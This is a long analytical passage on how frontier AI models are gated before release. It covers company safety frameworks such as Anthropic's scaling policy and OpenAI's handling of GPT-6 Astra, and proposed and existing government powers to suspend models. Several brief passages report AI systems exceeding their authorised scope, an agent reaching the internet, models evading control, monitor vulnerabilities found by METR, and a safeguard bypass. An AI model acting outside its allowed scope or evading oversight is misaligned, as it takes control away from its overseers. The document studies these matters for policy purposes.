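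Companies differ in when and how they test. Microsoft runs a first set of tests during pre-training, after pre-training, and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores worse than another company's model that is definitely below it. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in testing the other company's model carries over to G42's assessment of its own.

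A manager nearly always decides whether a model passes the gate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides and may accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks, and wants public standards to replace that system.

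All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and seven include a promise to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Nine have a condition for halting deployment and eight have one for halting development, but the two groups are not made up of all the same companies.

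| What the framework may halt | Companies |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Neither | Cohere |

AI companies' promises range from firm to vague. Meta says it will stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk. Nvidia mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

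xAI's framework has the most exact pass marks. To be deployed, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the results can check whether a model passed, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would meet the MASK requirement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

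Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

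Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing. Tests in one field weren't designed to show the required safety margin, and the company had replaced some of the tasks specified for measuring autonomy. Anthropic considered the risk minimal. The next version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic thus relaxed requirements it had missed, although the longer interval may well have led to better tests.

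Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not secure such a model even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights and pause pre-training of any model at least as capable.

By February 2026 this policy was becoming hard to apply. Anthropic said on 10 February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional pledge.

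Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

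Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz reports that some now consider all such commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Even if a lone pause would do little for the world's safety, as Anthropic argues, the old pledge told employees, governments and rivals what the company would do after a bad result, and it was most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice.

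Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research). If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

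If Anthropic had a highly capable model and one careless rival was three months behind, Anthropic would not have to wait, because it would have no clear lead and not every competitor would have strong safeguards. A test result is therefore no longer enough to keep this gate closed. Anthropic also needs to know how far its rivals have got, and it admits that it often won't know. Neither commitment would cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research, though Anthropic plans other safeguards for such a model.

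### Crossing the research threshold

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research.

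One way to reach the research threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, probably because of automation. If a normal year's gains were equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, doubling the rate would make a year's gains equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Since July, the threshold has not counted as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate.

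On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expectations of future models and the overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated the day before that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much this trigger depends on a forecast.

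Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. The first commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects, and Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

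These steps suggest that a company without a binding pledge may still hold back. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The article accepts that there was some delay, because the company's prospectus had mentioned one of more than a month and false statements there carry legal risk. It objects that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends. Anthropic had also continued to release products, including two new models on 9 November.

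### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra are a test of what happens when a released model crosses a company's highest threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence. The framework's highest tier for hacking, which corresponds to Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

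An unclear result therefore counted against the model, and it contributed to OpenAI's August pause in RL training and the stricter containment and monitoring that followed. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in hacking. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

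OpenAI began giving customers access on 3 September, two days after classifying the model as Critical. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards it specified were sufficient. A Critical model can therefore pass the gate while keeping the ability that made it Critical. The restrictions on customers would not constrain someone who stole a copy of the weights.

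Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The two models had different problems. OpenAI could deal with Astra's hacking ability by limiting who could use it and for what. A model that exceeds its instructions may do so during an ordinary task for an honest customer, and filtering dangerous requests does little to prevent that. The decision was probably also easier because OpenAI already had Astra to sell, so it was only postponing an upgrade, and because the news came during its 11-day halt after an agent had reached the internet. OpenAI still made the decision itself and could reverse it.

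Shelving the release also left the weights with OpenAI. Its governance framework bars the company from deploying a model with too much remaining risk unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk, but does not require it to delete the weights or give up access to them. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights and requires more than one person to approve access, but it can still use the model internally. Internal use matters here because a model that ignores the limits of its task could damage OpenAI's systems before any customer sees it.

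### Gates before internal deployment

The mandatory alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced for Astra addresses this danger. But OpenAI requires it only before "broader" internal deployment, so a smaller group can use the model before then. Some early use is unavoidable because someone has to run the tests, so the protection depends on how many people are in that group and which systems the model can reach.

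The *Preparedness Framework* also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time staff may have been using the model for weeks.

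The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for having a separate framework for legal compliance with no binding rules on internal deployment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports this criticism and Amodei's reply, which lists costly decisions the company has made for safety, including a delay to Mythos. The reply is evidence of the company's intentions, but it does not establish binding rules on internal deployment.

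In November, Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90 days. Safety and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what separates it from capabilities research. A waiting period is an evaluation gate only if a bad result can extend it, and 14 days is too short for a laboratory trial like the one with novices.

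### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders with access to a company's records could check many of these claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge.

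By December, according to Mathur, Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. The public still had little evidence of how the pledges would work in practice. After the second essay, Tech Trenches complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's delay. An evaluator with access to the training schedule and permission to publish could have confirmed or refuted it.

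The better-documented checks are shorter. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but published its review on 12 March, a month after the report came out.

Anthropic's policy has rules for outside reviews that an evaluator scheme could borrow. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, need approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. But a review is required only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic's board may finish considering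 the report before the reviewers finish.

Even permanent access would not give an evaluator the power to block a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Evaluators can help show whether a developer is willing. To require developers to hold models back, he proposes letting regulators block training, internal deployment and commercial release when they judge the risk unacceptable.

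Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks domestic measures would still be too weak. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It would therefore probably need an international agreement. Mathur says that lead is generally six to 12 months. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay uses up about a tenth to a quarter of it.

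## Government power to block or suspend a model

Amodei wants regulators to be able to hold a model back, but few laws let them. Rules on advanced AI differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. A model that needs advance approval stays unavailable until officials approve it, while one that officials can stop only after finding it dangerous stays available until they act. A duty to publish and report gives officials information but no say over the release. In early December 2026, the European Union had a power to stop models and California had a reporting duty, but neither the EU nor the United States required advance approval for general-purpose models.

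### Duties to publish and report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but no official may block a release because of what a report contains.

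New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. The remaining duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

Laws like these can give a company's own gate some legal force. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Arden, the fictional company, had promised to withhold any model that failed a certain test, releasing one anyway would be illegal. But Arden could change the framework first, since the bill would only require it to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Federal minimum requirements might limit such changes, but the developer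 would still decide whether to deploy.

Even reporting duties have met strong opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

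President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on cooperation. Under the Federal Register text, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. That first release may be limited to operators of critical infrastructure, for example, so the government could get access well before the public. Officials and the developer would choose the partners together. The order specifies no consequence for a developer that declines or a model that performs badly, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

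### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

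A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties, and its safety chapter comes closer to an evaluation gate. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they send the Commission a report on the model. The test comes before release, but the developer judges the result. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in 2025, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

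This arrangement works better for online services than for open weights. The Commission could make Arden stop selling access to its model in Europe, but it couldn't recall weights that Arden had already published.

### Approval in advance

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for the largest AI projects, similar to the one medicines and aircraft go through before sale. A developer would need one permission for a large training run and another to deploy the resulting model, and monitoring would continue after deployment. The developer would have to produce the evidence of safety, and a regulator would decide whether it was good enough.

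The separate permission to train would also cover harm inside the company, although the regulator could examine only the plan, earlier models and the developer's security. Salvador identifies five main difficulties: developers might deploy without permission, the criteria for a model's readiness are unsettled, experiments on models are unreliable, harmless models need a way out of the process, and the paperwork could become excessive. The lock could partly address the first, but the other four would remain even if every developer obeyed the law.

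Two bills in Congress would require reviews before deployment. The narrower one, the American AI Security Act, was introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

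This would give test results legal force, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 does not. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. The deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers. However, if the government had too few testers to finish in time, the mandatory review could become only a wait of a month or two. Even 60 days would be too short for a laboratory trial like the one with novices.

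The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them.

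Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The regulator would have wide discretion in applying this definition, because today's models exceed people at some broad kinds of work and fail at others. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their right to exist.

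If the pause's ban on modifying covered systems had no exception for safety, a developer that discovered a dangerous tendency in a released model could not retrain the model to remove it. The developer would have to rely on filters or withdraw the model until the new department was ready.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access, and it could allow the model to run with particular safeguards in place. This power would cover training runs and models used only by staff, which most reporting duties and release gates do not.

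A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve publicly unavailable help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count.

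The word "imminent" restricts the power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the harm itself might be years away. A model that could help somebody build a weapon in 2029 arguably presents a risk now. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, but Congress could settle this by specifying how soon the harm must be likely.

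The finding also doesn't depend on any particular test. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment must apply them before the finding is made. Otherwise, written facts and reasons are enough. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who runs the rest of the scheme, but may overrule that official.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent. Suppose Arden receives a provisional order on 1 March.

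| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for Arden to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if Arden used all ten days |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, 45 days after it began |
| 9 July | A final order issued on 10 April lapses, after 90 days |

At the hearing, Arden would see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that the danger is more likely than not. The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, so the department that imposed the suspension would also judge it.

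Arden generally couldn't go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, which in this example is 40 days after the model stopped. It could argue earlier that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge checks the Secretary's reasoning and doesn't decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. The model would stay suspended during the case unless the court ordered otherwise.

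The Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days, with no limit on renewals, but would have to make a new finding each time. Arden could apply for release at any point and would have to get an answer within 14 days. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger.

Arden couldn't escape the order by adjusting the weights slightly, because it would normally cover modified versions. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so it might be willing to pay that. But anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

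The bill thus creates a substantial power to block a model but sets no test that a model must pass before release. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers, and their findings could alert the Secretary. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A very useful model could meet this standard with a larger risk of disaster than a less useful one, and two assessors could easily disagree because they valued the benefits differently.

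### A judge or an official

In October 2026 Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill with similar harm thresholds of more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

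The draft would give officials less power. According to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian summary of Reuters reporting, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop a model, and no agency could suspend one on its own. Evaluators who found an immediate danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their work. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

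A judge with no stake in the department's reputation is a better check than a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary. But judges know little about AI, and a court that waits for full evidence from both sides could be too slow to stop an attack in progress. American courts already handle urgent cases by issuing short restraining orders and hearing both sides within days. A law could similarly let the Secretary suspend a model for perhaps 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

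The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give this power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

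The requirement to maintain an off switch is useful, because an order achieves little if the company can't carry it out. But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not apply to the kind of event that prompted it. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "the system" means a particular model, the bill would exempt every new model for its first months on the market.

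The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's October draft was about imminent harm, while the power Amodei proposed in November would extend to any model too powerful to contain easily. The November proposals would also require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

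| Proposal | Who could hold a model back | On what basis | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |
| Anthropic's October draft | A judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent harm | The model stays available |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | The model stays available |
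| American AI Security Act | NSA | Recommendations from a mandatory review | The developer may release it after the deadline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | No approval yet | The model stays locked |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already caused a leading model to be suspended, without any of these bills. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model became unavailable to all users on 12 June, after an export-control order concerning a way around its safeguards. The government cleared it on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments.

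Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement, was ten days old when the model closed. The closure was legally compatible with the order, because the disclaimer covers only what its own section authorises and does not remove any power agencies have under other laws. But a developer that had read the order could reasonably have expected the government not to decide which models people could use.

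Supporters of such a power can point to its speed and to the limits of testing before release. Users and researchers often discover ways around safeguards only after release, when far more people are trying than during testing. Even a strict approval scheme would miss some of them, so the government would still need a way to stop a model later. Fable 5 was back within 18 days, less time than the FRONTIER Act would allow for deciding a hearing. Because it was an online service, closing it removed people's access.

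The case is limited as a precedent because export law wasn't designed to judge AI safety. It controls who may receive a technology, especially abroad, but a failed safeguard is just as dangerous when an American criminal gets past it. No published threshold defined how much risk from a bypass justified closing a model, and the classified benchmark for cyber abilities that Order 14409 called for wasn't due until August. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the usual federal rules on hearings and judicial review, so a company has little chance of a quick appeal to an independent body.

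This makes it unclear whether the model returned because Anthropic repaired a serious weakness or because the weakness was never serious enough to justify suspending it. A written standard would have let outsiders tell the difference. It would also have protected the company in negotiations, because a developer losing revenue every day has a strong reason to accept whatever commitments officials ask for, including ones that have little to do with the danger.

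The FRONTIER Act would require a provisional order to describe the danger and state what would end the suspension, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Section 8 of the bill would be the only authority any federal official, including the President, could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that violated this limit. But an official might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

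It would help less in a short suspension. If Anthropic had received a provisional order on 12 June and requested a hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary could have waited until 22 July to decide. The suspension would have ended before then, without a hearing decision or ordinary court review. The public might not have seen the order either, since the bill requires publication only of final orders. Anthropic's October draft, which requires a judge, would have given the company a stronger position in a case like its own.

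### Freedom of speech

American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get an export licence to publish encryption source code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the requirement unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the question remained open.

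Publishing model weights is somewhat like publishing source code, since researchers share both to communicate results. But nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights and learn what they express, as a programmer can with source code. A court might therefore decide that weights are more like a machine than a document. The government's position would be even stronger for an online service, because an order would stop a company from operating a product without preventing anyone from describing how it works.

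If weights did count as speech, the procedure for blocking their release would matter as much as the danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to obtain a prompt decision from a judge. Anthropic's draft meets these requirements reasonably well. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but it could keep most disputes out of court for over a month, which would be difficult to defend if the order stopped a researcher from publishing weights. A quick hearing before a judge would therefore make an emergency power fairer and more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

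### Capture and misuse

A regulator that depends on companies for expertise may start to see their interests as its own. The companies subject to these rules are also helping to write them, as Anthropic's draft shows. Anthropic proposed limits that would bind it too, so its involvement isn't evidence that the draft is bad. But a large developer can afford tests, auditors and lawyers that a smaller rival can't.

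The FRONTIER Act would require auditors who assess the largest developers to hold a licence. The licence would require them to show independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could lose it if models they had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether auditors were actually independent. However, after a catastrophe, victims could sue auditors only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

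The bill has fewer protections against capture or favouritism in the Commerce Department itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes recent allegations about how the department handled exports of AI chips. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated a large Nvidia customer for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Giving one political appointee the final say over every frontier model is a problem whether or not the allegations are true.

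A Secretary could misuse the power by shutting down a disfavoured company's model or by leaving a favoured company's alone. The bill's hearings and court review address only the first misuse, because a developer can challenge an order but section 8 gives the public no way to demand one. An approval scheme has the same weakness, since a refused developer has a strong reason to sue, while the people at risk from a wrongly approved model may never learn of it. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals would help somewhat.

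Clear criteria would help against both kinds of misuse. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a law should establish what evidence justifies a shutdown, who may order it and whether the company has ever practised one. The NSA could keep its tests secret as long as the level of danger that leads to refusal is public.

### Agencies without enough staff

Finding people who can use these powers is much harder than writing them into law. The FRONTIER Act would give an Under Secretary, whose position doesn't yet exist, 180 days from passage to issue rules on company frameworks, auditors' licences and the model changes that require a new assessment. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules.

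Mandatory reviews would require permanent staff. If there were 30 new models a year and each took one NSA team 30 days to review, the agency would need two and a half teams working without a break. If each model also had four substantial changes a year needing new reviews, it would need more than 12 teams. The people able to do this work could earn far more at the companies whose models they would test.

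Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk. If the NSA lacked capacity too, it could miss the deadline in his bill, and the model could then be released. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a staffing shortage would instead block development, because no covered development could resume until the new department was fully staffed. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. An agency could pay for more testers by charging developers for reviews, as the US drug regulator does.

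### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

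The bill's supporters have since disagreed about whether states could keep stricter rules. The original bill would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports. This includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain approval before training or releasing a model, so no state could create its own gate. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might proceed without him.

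On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate SAFE AI Act. According to a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create a targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the outline, states could go further. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

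Senators have mostly offered frameworks. Mark Warner's framework includes a different proposal with the same name, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including unsafe self-improvement.

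Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House on their own, but most bills need 60 votes to proceed in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every seat were filled, overriding him would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump may be more willing to sign a bill that gives an emergency power to his own Secretary of Commerce than one that creates a new department to license the industry. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

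## Training runs and copies that a gate does not reach

An American law can stop a developer in the United States, but not a developer in another country, a training run no official knows about, or someone who already has a copy of a model.

### Conditions a gate depends on

Barnett argues that a limit on training compute works only while training a dangerous model takes a large, monitored cluster of chips and models below the limit are harmless. A gate with a compute trigger depends on the same conditions, and officials also have to know where the large clusters are. If Arden trained a dangerous model in a data centre that no regulator had heard of, or with less compute than the threshold, nobody would test it.

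Barnett describes 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. These bear most directly on a gate:

| Development | Condition it weakens | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Officials know the clusters | Difficult to reverse |
| More factories make advanced chips | Officials know the clusters | Difficult to reverse |
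| States refuse inspection | Officials know the clusters | Reversible |
| Chip owners defeat monitoring | Somebody monitors the clusters | Reversible |
| Developers spread training over many small sites | Dangerous models need large clusters | Difficult to reverse |
| Training becomes more efficient | Dangerous models need large clusters, and small ones are harmless | Almost impossible to reverse |

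The other two developments that Barnett calls reversible, the influence of AI companies and governments' unwillingness to punish violations, are political. A government that turns inspectors away can admit them later, but researchers can't unlearn a cheaper way to train a model. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and even a reversible decision can have lasting effects. If a country refuses inspections for five years and buys chips throughout, inspectors admitted later won't be able to find out where all the chips went.

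### Keeping track of chips

The number of chips that officials can't find matters more than their share of the total. Suppose the world had 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and officials knew where 98% of them were. The other 200,000 would be more than enough for Arden's run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if somebody could bring them together. That run would take about 88,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed for 100 days.

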